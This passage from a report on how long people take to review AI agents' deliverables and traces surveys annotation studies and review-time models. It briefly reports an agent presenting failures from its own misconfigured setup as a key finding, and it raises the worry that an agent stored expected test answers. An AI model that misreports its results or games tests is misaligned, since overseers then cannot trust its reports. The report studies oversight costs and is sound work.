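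To certify a deliverable, a grader may also have to check material she could skip if she were only ranking it. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although Hong and colleagues explain that the setup was at fault. A grader comparing two write-ups might well prefer the one with the striking result. To certify it, she would have to ask why so many answers were missing and look at the settings or the raw output.

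The difference affects GDPval's cost rule, because Patwardhan and colleagues used the time experts took to rank deliverables as the time a professional would need to decide whether to accept one. GPT-5's saving disappears if that decision takes 153 minutes instead of 109, or 40% longer. A firm can avoid the problem by timing its own reviewers on real decisions. Recording accepted and rejected work separately would also let it tell how its review hours will change as the agents get better.

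## Timing people who read an agent's trace

A deliverable can be right even though the work behind it was wrong. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that correctly answered a trivia question with the name of an actor, Bill McCutcheon. According to the trace, one agent had proposed Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching and Marlon Brando after four more. When an agent later had to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, it described him in its reasoning as a software engineer but still answered yes. Someone who needs only this one answer can ignore these mistakes, but a firm deciding whether to send the same agents a thousand more questions needs to know about the faulty check, and it would have to read the trace to find it.

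The engineer with the trading program has a similar reason to read the agent's trace, because the agent may have stored the expected answers. Most of the evidence on how long this reading takes comes from researchers who build datasets of agents' mistakes. They report between 20 minutes and about three hours of human time per trace, depending largely on what they asked the readers to do.

### Labelling every error

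In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces of agents working on either GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, or SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real bugs to fix in software projects. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through each trace one span at a time. A span is a recorded step, such as a call to the model or to a tool. The annotators noted each error's location, type and severity, and the evidence for it. They also scored each run as a whole on four scales, including reliability and security.

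Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each.

| Average per trace | GAIA | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 8.3 | 32.6 |
| Tokens in the raw log | 287,000 | 617,000 |
| Annotation | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Four verification rounds | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Total human time | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so finishing a whole GAIA log in 30 minutes would require reading about 7,000 words a minute. The annotators evidently skipped most of each log. Raw logs are full of technical data that a reader can ignore, so their token counts predict reading time poorly.

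According to *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), an experienced engineer would need about an hour for a SWE-Bench task. Annotation and verification together take two hours, so the review ratio is 2, more than seven times GDPval's ratio for deliverables. Annotation alone takes 40 minutes, which is still a ratio of about 0.67.

A reviewer who only had to accept or reject a bug fix could be faster than the annotators, who had to classify every error and write up the evidence. But she might also need to check things outside the trace, such as whether a web page really contained what the agent reported. The annotators didn't do this, and Deshpande and colleagues note that it would have taken longer.

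Verification took about 70% of the time and changed only 5 to 6% of the spans. If all 63 traces in those figures went through all four rounds, the researchers spent about 80 minutes for each span they changed. A firm could probably manage with fewer rounds, although the low rate of changes could also mean that the checkers missed the same errors as the annotators.

SWE-Bench traces had about four times as many spans as GAIA traces but took only a third longer to annotate (40 minutes rather than 30). These two measurements can't determine how fast reading time grows with trace length, because the formula R = k + aL^b has three unknowns. The growth exponent b depends on k, the time annotators needed to understand each task. If k were zero, b would be about 0.2. If k were 20 minutes, the remaining 10 and 20 minutes of reading would give an exponent of 0.5. A k of 27 minutes would give about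 1.1, and 28 minutes would give 1.3.

Span counts are also a weak substitute for task length. Web research and bug fixing call for different kinds of reading, and the counts depend on what one includes. In the verification figures, the GAIA traces are longer by this measure, with an average of 21 spans across 33 traces, compared with about 15 across 30 SWE-Bench traces (444 spans in total).

### Finding the step where a run failed

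An annotator has less to write if she only has to find the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset built from 184 logs of multi-agent systems that had answered a question wrongly. For each log, three experts named the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

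To find the decisive mistake, the experts had to follow each agent's reasoning and judge whether each action helped or misled the others. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they went through its browsing history and visited the sites themselves to check whether the information was there at all. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mattered most.

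The three experts divided the 184 logs equally, about 61 each, and marked the labels they were unsure of, which were between 15% and 30% of each expert's total. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and then each expert reviewed another's labels. All this work took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 hours in total, which is 27.5 minutes of human time per log. Each log had at least two readers, so one reading took less than 14 minutes on average.

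Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) mistakenly assume in *MAADBENCH* that all three experts labelled every log, so they give the same 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator. That would total 253 hours, three times what the experts reported. Their cost estimate of $9.20 per log, at $20 an hour, is correct because it treats the 27.5 minutes as the total time per log.

Even the correct figure is probably too low for long traces. The agents took ten steps or fewer in 126 of the 184 logs, and between 5 and 130 steps in the other 58. If the short logs took 15 minutes each, for instance, the others would have averaged about 55 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also left out most GAIA runs from the system with the longer logs, because annotating them was too complex.

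The experts had another advantage over a reviewer at a firm because they knew every run had failed. The reviewer doesn't know whether a run is sound, and so has to keep reading even after finding nothing wrong in the first half of the trace.

### Reviewing recordings of people

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer reviews. The benchmark tests whether AI models can judge long computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or designing a logo. Its traces are 850 recordings of people doing the tasks without AI. Each recording has a screenshot for every step, and the median length is 121 steps.

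The annotators made the recordings in pairs with slightly different instructions. Swapping the instructions produces a trace that looks complete but doesn't do what was asked. In one swapped example, the person finishes the requested work on a project board but also posts an unrequested message to the whole company. The final screen often doesn't show such a mistake. When a model judged a set of these traces from only the instruction and the last screenshot, it did no better than guessing.

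The company that supplied the recordings reported these hours:

| Stage | Hours per task |
|---|---|
| Designing and recording the task | 4.00 |
| First review | 1.70 |
| Review of the mistake category | 0.25 |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 |

The reviews add up to 3.15 hours, or 79% of the roughly four hours spent designing and recording. This percentage measures quality control of human recordings for a dataset, so a firm shouldn't use it as a review ratio for agents' work. The four hours also include inventing the task and preparing the software. The recordings last about 12 minutes on average, and the reviews took about 16 times as long.

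The 15-minute stage is the closest to an ordinary verdict. Reviewers checked whether each recording violated the swapped instruction and, if so, how. They knew the annotators had designed the pairs to mismatch, and they confirmed all 850 as mismatches. Establishing that a recording followed its own instruction was harder. Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of the 850 matched recordings because they couldn't resolve the reviewers' concerns, even though a person had made each recording to carry out its instruction.

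The supplier estimated that the project would take 1,960 hours, but it took 6,077.5. Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra rounds of review, but designing and recording alone took 3,400 hours, more than the whole estimate, so the reviews explain only part of it.

### Starting from a model's suggestions

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, found unguided reading too slow to attempt. They collected 1,243 failed traces, averaging 65,100 tokens each, from agents that research questions on the web. At 240 words a minute, reading an average trace in full would take about 3.4 hours, and reading them all about 4,200 hours. Three-quarters of the text is search results and web page content the agent retrieved. A reader can't safely skip this material, because in a quarter of the failures it contained the correct answer and the agent didn't use it.

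The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 read each trace first, along with the question, the agent's wrong answer and the correct answer. It proposed a few regions where the error might be, with reasons. One of four annotators then checked the proposals against the trace and could move, relabel or discard them.

Liang and colleagues don't report how long this took. If the suggestions let an annotator read only a fifth of the trace, she would need about 40 minutes instead of 3.4 hours. Pisupati and colleagues timed people who checked errors that models had flagged. The checks took about 20 minutes for a customer-service trace and 30 minutes for a data-analysis trace, which isn't much less than the first annotation in TRAIL, although the tasks differ. The annotators still had to read around each flag, and some flags were false alarms. They disagreed with about 12% of the locations flagged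 by even the most accurate model.

Suggestions can also bias the annotator. She may accept a plausible explanation without looking for an earlier cause, and she is less likely to notice an error in a part of the trace that the model didn't flag. Pisupati and colleagues skipped traces without any flags, because checking those would have meant doing the whole evaluation from scratch, so their data can show false alarms but not errors the models missed. Liang and colleagues had only one annotator per trace, so no second reader could catch a bad suggestion that the first had accepted.

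A firm would usually get worse suggestions than these annotators did. Claude had the correct answer when it read the traces, but a firm that already had the answer wouldn't have needed the agent. Liang and colleagues also tested systems without the correct answer. The best one, which used GPT-5.5, placed the critical error within the acceptable range in 59% of traces, so a reviewer who relied on it would start in the wrong place about four times out of ten.

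A model can save time without pointing to an error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators factual summaries of traces averaging 156 steps. The summaries helped annotators navigate the traces but contained no judgement about what went wrong. Even so, two annotators chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding traces with more than 63,000 steps, Claude drafted the labels and two people then reviewed each complete trace. This mainly saves writing, so it is slower than reading only the regions a model flags, but the reviewers can find errors that the model missed.

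A firm that uses suggestions can measure how much they influence its reviewers. The Annotrace tool records whether a person or a model produced each label, so the firm could count how often reviewers accept a suggestion unchanged. The firm could also have someone read a few of the same traces without suggestions and compare the results.

### When the trace costs more than the deliverable

None of these studies timed people on both the trace and the deliverable of the same task, so any comparison of the two has to use different kinds of work.

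| What people reviewed | Human time | Task length | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval deliverable | 109 minutes | 404 minutes | 0.27 |
| PaperBench deliverable, assumed cost | 12 hours | Over 48 hours | Below 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench trace, annotation only | 40 minutes | About 1 hour | 0.67 |
| SWE-Bench trace, with verification | 120 minutes | About 1 hour | 2 |

When an agent does a lot of work to produce something short, its trace takes longer to read than its output. The search agents' final answers average between about 210 and 1,210 tokens, depending on the agent, so reading one would take under five minutes, while reading the trace would take hours. The same is true of a one-line bug fix that follows a long investigation.

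Judging the deliverable takes more time when it is long and has to meet many requirements. A PaperBench grader has hundreds of criteria to check, so a few hours reading the trace would add comparatively little to the total time. The same is true of a long report, or a design where the main question is whether the client can use it.

The choice of agent also affects reading time. Liang and colleagues ran eight agents on the same pool of questions, and the failed traces averaged about 24,400 tokens for one agent and 118,300 for another. If reading time is proportional to trace length, switching from the first agent to the second could increase it nearly fivefold for tasks of the same length. A firm that wants to predict reading time should therefore record the length of its agents' traces as well as the length of its tasks.

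As with deliverables, rejecting bad work takes less time than approving good work. In Liang and colleagues' data, the median critical error comes 58% of the way through the trace, so a reviewer who recognises it can often skip a large part of the trace. Reviewers can't always tell from a trace what went wrong. Annotators discarded 431 of the initial 1,674 failed runs, in some cases because the log was incomplete or lacked the decisive evidence.

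For the trading program, the engineer's eight-hour review covers the code and the results. If the agent's log contained 500,000 tokens of readable text, reading all of it would add 26 hours, making the whole review nearly as long as the 40-hour job. If her only worry is that the agent stored the expected outputs, she can search the log for where the agent opened the test trades and read those parts. That might take less than an hour, but she would probably miss any problem she hadn't thought to search for.

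## Counting the time reviewers spend acquiring context

Before the engineer can judge the new trading program, she has to know what the firm asked for, what the test data contain and which oddities of the old program the traders depend on. If the old program rounds prices strangely, for example, she needs to know whether that was intentional. She has worked on the program for years, so she can start almost at once. A contractor would first have to acquire this context, and k is the time that takes.

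Someone who does the job herself learns the same things, but that time counts towards the task length, L. She finishes knowing why each part of the code looks as it does, because she made the decisions. If an agent does the work, she gets the code without that knowledge. Working alongside an AI may not help much. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that when programmers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, their performance on existing code was no longer tied to how well they understood it.

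### Outside contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a software maintainer can often guess the cause of a bug from past bugs, and knows whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough fix.

To see how much this matters, they took five recent issues (requests for fixes or changes) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one of them in two. They have times for both a maintainer and an outside contractor on four of the resulting six tasks:

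| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

The paper's summary, that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, is about right, but it is based on only four pairs of times. Two of the contractors' solutions also didn't get full marks. The solution for issue 8 still needed changes before anyone could merge it, so 113 minutes probably understates how long a finished fix would have taken.

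The difference in minutes between contractors and insiders varies much less than the ratio. Contractors seem to have spent about 80 extra minutes getting oriented, whatever the task. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, but contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the repository used. The ratio doesn't imply that an outsider would need 5 to 18 weeks for a job that takes an insider one week.

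Another comparison in the same paper also suggests that unfamiliarity with the code slows people proportionally less on longer tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. On four fixes in the under-15-minute group, METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes, about eight times the 4 minutes assumed for someone familiar with the code. On two fixes in the one-to-four-hour group, they averaged 132 minutes, about 10% more than the assumed 120. The comparison covers only six tasks, and the times for engineers familiar with the code are estimates.

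Reviewing seems to require less context than fixing. When both groups scored AI agents' solutions to the METR issues, contractors took 8 minutes per run on average and maintainers 3.5. Repetition may partly explain why the gap was only 4.5 minutes. The agents made about 18 runs per task, so if one contractor scored all the runs for a task, 80 minutes of learning would add about 4.5 minutes per run, enough to account for the whole gap.

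The contractors' scores were less consistent than the maintainers', with correlations of 50 to 60% compared with 88 to 91%. Outside reviewers may therefore be both slower and less reliable, and those who are quick may have skipped learning some of the context.

An outsider who needed 80 minutes to prepare to review a five-minute fix would take far longer than a maintainer would take to do the work. For a 40-hour job, 80 minutes is about 3% of the task length, and the firm could reasonably accept that extra time to get an independent opinion. The ratio also depends on whose time the firm uses as the task length, L. A 3.5-minute review of issue 11 would have a ratio of 0.7 using the maintainer's time and 0.04 using the contractor's.

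### How much of programming is understanding

Programmers spend most of their time working out what existing code does. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) followed 78 professional developers on seven projects at two Chinese companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. On average, they spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigating between files and pages, and 5% on editing.

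Their software recorded mouse and keyboard events in programming tools, browsers and document editors. It counted reading, inspection and any pause between one second and five minutes as comprehension. This included pauses when the developer wasn't thinking about the code, so the 58% is probably somewhat too high. To check the method, the researchers went through four hours of screen recordings with each of two developers, and the percentages agreed to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

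Other studies give different shares. Xia and colleagues cite earlier figures of 35%, from an experiment with 10 people, and 70%, from a study that tracked 18 people only inside their programming tools. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) found a median of 50% across 34 changes, with wide variation.

These percentages don't estimate k, because they include understanding that developers gained while working on the problem. They do suggest why review takes longer than the small amount of typing would imply. In a 40-hour job with these shares, a person would spend about two hours editing and 23 understanding. A reviewer avoids the editing but needs some of the understanding, and how much depends on what she has to certify.

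Code reviewers usually acquire context before inspecting the code. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud as they carried out 25 real reviews from their own queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer built context first. The reviewers used the title and description of the change in 21 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the earlier discussion in 10. In a fifth of the sessions they also had to consult other changes to the same software.

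The researchers attribute the two exceptions to reviewers who already had plenty of context. One reviewer who approves every change to her project moved through the code almost without stopping, but said a completely new kind of change could take her an hour to work out. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites a survey in which reviewers likewise said unfamiliar files took them longer.

### Why short tasks make review look sublinear

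When a task is short, reviewers spend most of their time acquiring context, and this time, k, hardly changes if the task gets a little longer. Someone who times only short reviews will therefore see review time rise slowly and may conclude that the growth exponent b is well below 1.

The invented values from the first section (k of half an hour, a of 0.2) show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the true exponent is 1.3. A manager who compares total review times at two lengths, without subtracting k, gets these exponents:

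| Task lengths compared | Total review times | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes and 1 hour | 32 and 42 minutes | 0.20 |
| 1 and 4 hours | 0.7 and 1.7 hours | 0.65 |
| 4 and 40 hours | 1.7 and 24.7 hours | 1.16 |

At any particular length, the apparent exponent is

b × (R − k)/R

which is the true exponent multiplied by the share of review time that goes on reading. With these values it stays below 1 until the task is about five hours long. Up to that point the review ratio falls as tasks lengthen, and beyond it the ratio rises. A firm that tried out agents on two-hour jobs would see review getting relatively cheaper and could extend the trend to 40-hour jobs, where it has reversed.

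Task lengths also include a fixed amount of preparation time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. At those lengths, a review ratio compares one person's preparation with another's and measures little of the work itself.

### Whether the context cost grows with the task

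The formula treats k as a constant, which is plausible for knowledge of the project. The trading firm's conventions are the same whether the agent changes one function or rewrites the program, and the METR contractors' steady 80 minutes is consistent with a constant k. But the maintainers' times on those issues ranged only from 5 to 20 minutes, so we can't tell from this comparison whether k stays constant at 40 hours.

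The size of the project may matter more than the length of the task. In *GazePrinter* (2026), 14 programmers said they would need hours to understand a new codebase and 8 said days, depending largely on its size. These are guesses, and some programmers meant getting an overview while others meant knowing the code well enough to change it. Project size had no clear effect on the developers Xia and colleagues tracked, who spent 63% of their time on comprehension in a project of 10 million lines, 52% in one of 11 million and 53% in one of 300,000. The two largest projects may differ mainly because the first was in maintenance and the second still in development. Overall, developers on maintenance projects spent a significantly higher share of their time on comprehension.

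The agent's own decisions during a long task also become context the reviewer needs. Over a 40-hour task, the agent chooses data formats, abandons approaches and works around problems, and a reviewer who doesn't know about a choice may mistake its consequences for errors. Suppose the agent makes one such decision for every two hours of task length, and the reviewer needs three minutes to learn about each. She would spend one hour learning about the decisions in a 40-hour task and four hours for a 160-hour task. If she also needs half an hour in each case to understand the project and the request, her total time acquiring context would triple from 1.5 to 4.5 hours as the task length quadrupled.

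If the firm kept k fixed at half an hour, it would wrongly count the extra time as reading. If the true exponent were 0.7 and a were 0.2, the firm would calculate an exponent of about 0.8 from those two jobs. Its budget would still have the right total hours for tasks of similar length, but it might choose the wrong way to reduce them. Better notes on the agent's decisions would reduce the time spent learning those decisions, while cutting the amount of code would mainly reduce reading time.

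The studies of reviewers don't show conclusively how fast this part of k grows, partly because people stop trying to understand everything. One reviewer told Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues that it was impossible to keep a large change in mind. Another relied on the automated tests when a change was really big. So logged review times could level off on long tasks because reviewers learn less, even though the amount they need to learn keeps rising.

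### Measuring the context cost

The easiest measure is the time from opening the work to the first comment, but a reviewer can comment on spelling long before understanding the work. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) used a stricter measure, the time until the reviewer wrote a comment that correctly identified a defect. Both measures include some time spent reading as well as time spent acquiring context, and neither produces a figure when the work has no faults to comment on. A firm could instead ask reviewers to press a button when they feel ready to start judging, although many will keep learning context after that.

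To estimate k without having to decide when preparation ends, the firm can have one reviewer judge two separate attempts at the same task. If the first review takes 3 hours and the second takes 2.2, k is roughly 0.8 hours. The order of the attempts should vary between reviewers, in case one attempt is easier to judge. GDPval's times for first gradings and for all gradings hint at a similar saving, but the figure for all gradings is too vague to subtract.

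A revised version of the same deliverable can't serve as the second attempt. On a third look at one change, a reviewer in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study skipped every file without comments, which saves reading time as well as time spent acquiring context. Comparing the start and end of a single review doesn't isolate context time either. In *First Come First Served* (2022), reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The experiment swapped the order of two files between groups, so the files' contents don't explain the difference. Reviewers could have spent the extra 2.5 minutes on the first file acquiring context, but they might also have grown tired or bored by the last file.

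The difference between an insider's and an outsider's review times on the same work measures only the time it takes to acquire the project knowledge the insider already has. It leaves out the time both spend learning what was requested and what the agent did. The firm should also compare their verdicts, because an outsider who never learns the project's conventions will appear to need little time to acquire context.

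Whichever method the firm uses, it should log the times rather than rely on reviewers' estimates. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 participants reviewed the code of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and then said how long they usually needed per file. Ten gave figures far above the measured time and 16 gave figures below it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how Meta records the time each reviewer spends looking at a change, and notes that other projects could easily add this to their review tools. The dates in a code-review system are a poor substitute. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), the time to a decision also depends on the length of the review queue, so it includes hours when nobody was looking at the code.

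### Lowering it

The simplest way to reduce k is to give the review to someone who already knows the project and helped define the task. Several reviewers in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study stressed how much time they saved by agreeing on an approach with the author beforehand. They could then check the change against what they expected instead of questioning the whole design. The discussion takes time too, but for delegated work someone at the firm has to write a request anyway, and that person can also do the review.

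Written explanations should help whoever reviews the work. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which developers spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand code. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of the sessions, and missing or unclear documents to 40%. The study didn't test whether adding comments shortens such sessions, but a firm can easily try asking an agent to record its main decisions. The reviewer still has to check that the record matches what the agent did.

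When a firm has several attempts at one task, a single reviewer can assess them all and learn the context only once. The average review time per attempt is then k/n + aL^b, where n is the number of attempts. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) organised its labelling of coding agents' traces this way. Each annotator took a task together with the traces from all 15 combinations of model and agent software, to get to know the task well and recognise similar failures. The paper reports no time saving, but if k were 80 minutes, the time spent on context would fall to about five minutes per trace. However, a reviewer who misunderstands the request may misjudge all 15 traces. Dividing one long task among several reviewers increases the total time spent on context, because each of them has to learn it.

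*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested whether linking an agent's answer to its evidence saves time. In 96 traces of agents doing web tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The HANSEL tool uses a language model to pick out the pages behind an answer, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts. A reviewer can see at once, for example, that the agent searched Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the location on the same page.

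Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of five minutes per answer. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary interface that showed the answer and links to its sources, and they could read the agent's full list of steps in both. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, or 22% less time. They were right 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

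Some of the saving is time spent acquiring context, because people using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser to see how it reached its answer. We can't tell from the experiment how the saving would grow on longer work. If it stayed at 22%, the engineer would save almost two hours of an eight-hour review, but if it were a fixed amount per answer, she would save less than a minute.

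HANSEL could also lead a reviewer to trust an answer too quickly. It missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and some participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps. Participants were more confident with HANSEL (6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.8). But when the agent's answer was wrong, they still failed to submit the right one about a third of the time.

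## Working out whether review time grows slower or faster than the task

Once a firm has an estimate of the context cost, k, it can work out the growth exponent, b, from its own review times. Moving k to the left of R = k + aL^b and taking logarithms gives

log(R − k) = log a + b log L

which describes a straight line with slope b. The firm plots log(R − k) against log L for each job and reads off the slope. Suppose k is half an hour, and reviewing a 4-hour job and a 40-hour job takes 1.7 and 24.7 hours. The reading times are then 1.2 and 24.2 hours. Reading time rises about twentyfold while task length rises tenfold, and the base-10 logarithm of 20 is 1.3, so b is 1.3.

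### The data a fit needs

Two jobs are far too few to estimate b reliably, because some jobs are easier to review than others of the same length. Suppose a typical review differs from the time the line predicts by a factor of about 1.6, in either direction. The table shows the 95% margin of error on b for jobs whose lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, assuming the firm knows k and every task length exactly.

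| Task lengths | 30 reviews | 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 hours | ±0.9 | ±0.5 |
| 4 to 40 hours | ±0.27 | ±0.15 |
| 1 to 40 hours | ±0.17 | ±0.09 |

If task lengths differ only by a factor of two, even 100 reviews aren't enough to tell an exponent of 0.7 from one of 1.1. If they differ by a factor of ten, 30 reviews are just about enough to tell 1 from 1.3. Those 30 reviews would take about 120 hours at a review ratio of 0.25, but the firm has to do them anyway.

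Very short jobs widen the range of task lengths but make the estimated exponent more sensitive to errors in k. With b at 1.3 and the invented values used so far, reading takes only 12 minutes on a 1-hour job. If the firm overestimates k by six minutes, comparing a 1-hour job with a 40-hour job gives an exponent of 1.49 instead of 1.3, while comparing a 4-hour job with the 40-hour job gives 1.34. The firm can leave out jobs where context takes up most of the review, or use a nonlinear fit that estimates k, a and b together.

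The jobs should also be of the same kind and reviewed to the same standard, with times logged. If the firm delegates long jobs only when they come with good tests, long jobs will look quick to review because of the tests. A time limit on reviews has a similar effect. If graders for the *Remote Labor Index* always used their full 20 minutes, b would be zero no matter how long the projects were. A reviewer who skims long work will also log less time and probably miss more errors, which makes b lower than it would be at a constant standard.

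### The closest datasets

No public dataset appears to meet all these conditions. GDPval comes close, with logged grading times, one grading procedure and tasks of up to 100 hours. But Patwardhan and colleagues report average times, and the 220 tasks include only five from each occupation. Each task's length and grading time would be enough for a rough estimate of b.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of times for the same 220 tasks, and the data have been released. It reports how long an expert took alone and how long an expert took with AI, which was about 23% less on average. The time with AI includes writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and correcting it. Plotting the time with AI against the time alone would show how total human time grows with task length, but the time spent waiting and correcting could hide the growth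 in review time.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has the right range of task lengths, with 20 software tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. It grades all 1,300 runs automatically, so it has no human review times. Collecting them would take a lot of expert time, since at a review ratio of 0.2, reviewing one submission for the longest task would take 80 hours.

Some studies assume how review time grows with the task. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) tests when a person should check an agent that is writing a related-work section or building a web page, and it uses the draft's length as the effort each check takes. If a draft's length is proportional to the work behind it, this assumption sets b to 1.

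Software companies have records of many code reviews, but these mostly show how long each review stayed open. *DeputyDev* (2025) found almost no relation between the number of lines changed and how long the review lasted, with correlations of 0.004 to 0.095. In a model of review speed at Mozilla, *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) found that the number of lines added accounted for less than 5% of the relative importance, while the number of versions the author submitted accounted for 47%. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) found higher correlations, 0.42 to 0.48 in four projects, between a review's duration and the number of lines changed during the review.

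The durations include time spent waiting for a reviewer, so these results don't imply that large changes are quick to read. A correlation also doesn't determine b, the slope of the line, because it measures how closely the points follow the line.

### Why pooling studies gives a false slope

For lack of a suitable dataset, the table draws a line through pairs of review times from different studies, using figures from the earlier sections. It treats the PaperBench task as exactly 48 hours and the *Remote Labor Index* project as 10 hours with a 20-minute review.

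| Figures compared | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|
| GDPval and *Remote Labor Index* | −4.3 |
| SWE-Bench trace (annotation only) and GDPval | 0.53 |
| SWE-Bench trace (annotation only) and PaperBench at 12 hours | 0.75 |
| GDPval and PaperBench at 12 hours | 0.96 |
| GDPval and PaperBench at 30 hours | 1.4 |
| *Remote Labor Index* and PaperBench at 12 hours | 2.3 |

Because the reviewers were doing such different jobs, someone could use these figures to support almost any view of how review time grows.

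Pooling data from different kinds of work can give the wrong exponent even when every study is accurate. Suppose reviewing a bug fix always takes 60% of the task length and reviewing a report always takes 20%, so b is 1 for both. If the bug fixes take 1 and 4 hours and the reports take 10 and 40, a single line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.65. Review takes a smaller share of the task length for the longer jobs only because they are reports. A firm with several kinds of work can avoid this error by fitting parallel lines, with a separate a and k for each kind and a shared b. For these four jobs, that gives the correct exponent of 1.

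A single review ratio can also mislead when applied to tasks of a different length. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a blog post about the cost of proving software correct, points out that comparing ratios makes sense only if the two quantities have a linear relationship. GDPval's ratio of 0.27 comes from tasks averaging 6.7 hours. If k is negligible, the same kind of review for a 40-hour task would take 6.3 hours with b at 0.7, 10.8 hours with b at 1, and 18.5 hours with b at 1.3.

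### Liang's linear model

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) tries to derive the exponent from a theory of how people work with agents. The model treats a task as E small decisions, a fraction ν of which are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. In the trading program, deciding whether to keep the old program's odd rounding might be novel, while choosing a sorting method would be routine.

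Human effort, H, has four parts:

- **Specification** is telling the agent what to do. The person has to settle each novel decision, so this costs about νE.
- **Verification** is checking the output. Liang assumes that the person must inspect at least a fixed fraction of it, at a cost of c_vE.
- **Correction** is fixing errors. The agent's small errors accumulate like a random walk, so after E steps the work is typically off course by an amount proportional to √E. To stay within a fixed tolerance, the person has to step in at regular intervals, which costs c_cE.
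- **Decomposition** is splitting the job into pieces that an agent can handle, at a cost of c_dE.

Adding them up gives

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

Doubling the number of decisions (E) doubles the human effort (H). A better agent lowers the coefficients, but H stays proportional to E unless all four are zero. Liang concludes that human effort either grows linearly with the number of decisions or stays constant.

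This H covers more than review time, R. R includes verification and the part of correction spent finding errors, but not writing the request or splitting up the job. The model's E also counts decisions, so the model predicts b = 1 only if longer tasks contain about as many decisions per hour as shorter ones.

Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions with four kinds of agent. The fitted exponents were all within 0.004 of 1, but this was inevitable given the inputs. In the low-novelty case, 10% of decisions are novel and cost 1 unit each to specify, which comes to 0.10 per decision. Verification costs 0.05. The agent gets 70% of novel decisions and 5% of routine ones wrong, or 11.5% overall, and each error costs 2 units to correct, which adds 0.23. The total is 0.38 per decision for a task of any size. The same arithmetic reproduces all four results:

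| Agent | Effort per decision, by hand | Effort per decision, simulated | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.999 |
| Medium novelty | 0.840 | 0.841 | 1.004 |
| High novelty | 1.990 | 1.990 | 1.002 |
| High capability | 0.359 | 0.360 | 1.004 |

Liang acknowledges this, calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping" and writing that the model assumes the exponent more than it derives it. The paper also lists studies that fit the model, such as a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with AI on 246 tasks. But these studies measure how much human time AI saves or adds, and none measures how that time changes with task length, so they help estimate the model's coefficients but not its exponent.

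### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model depends on five assumptions, and Liang discusses how each could fail.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level choice can settle many smaller ones, so effort may be sublinear |
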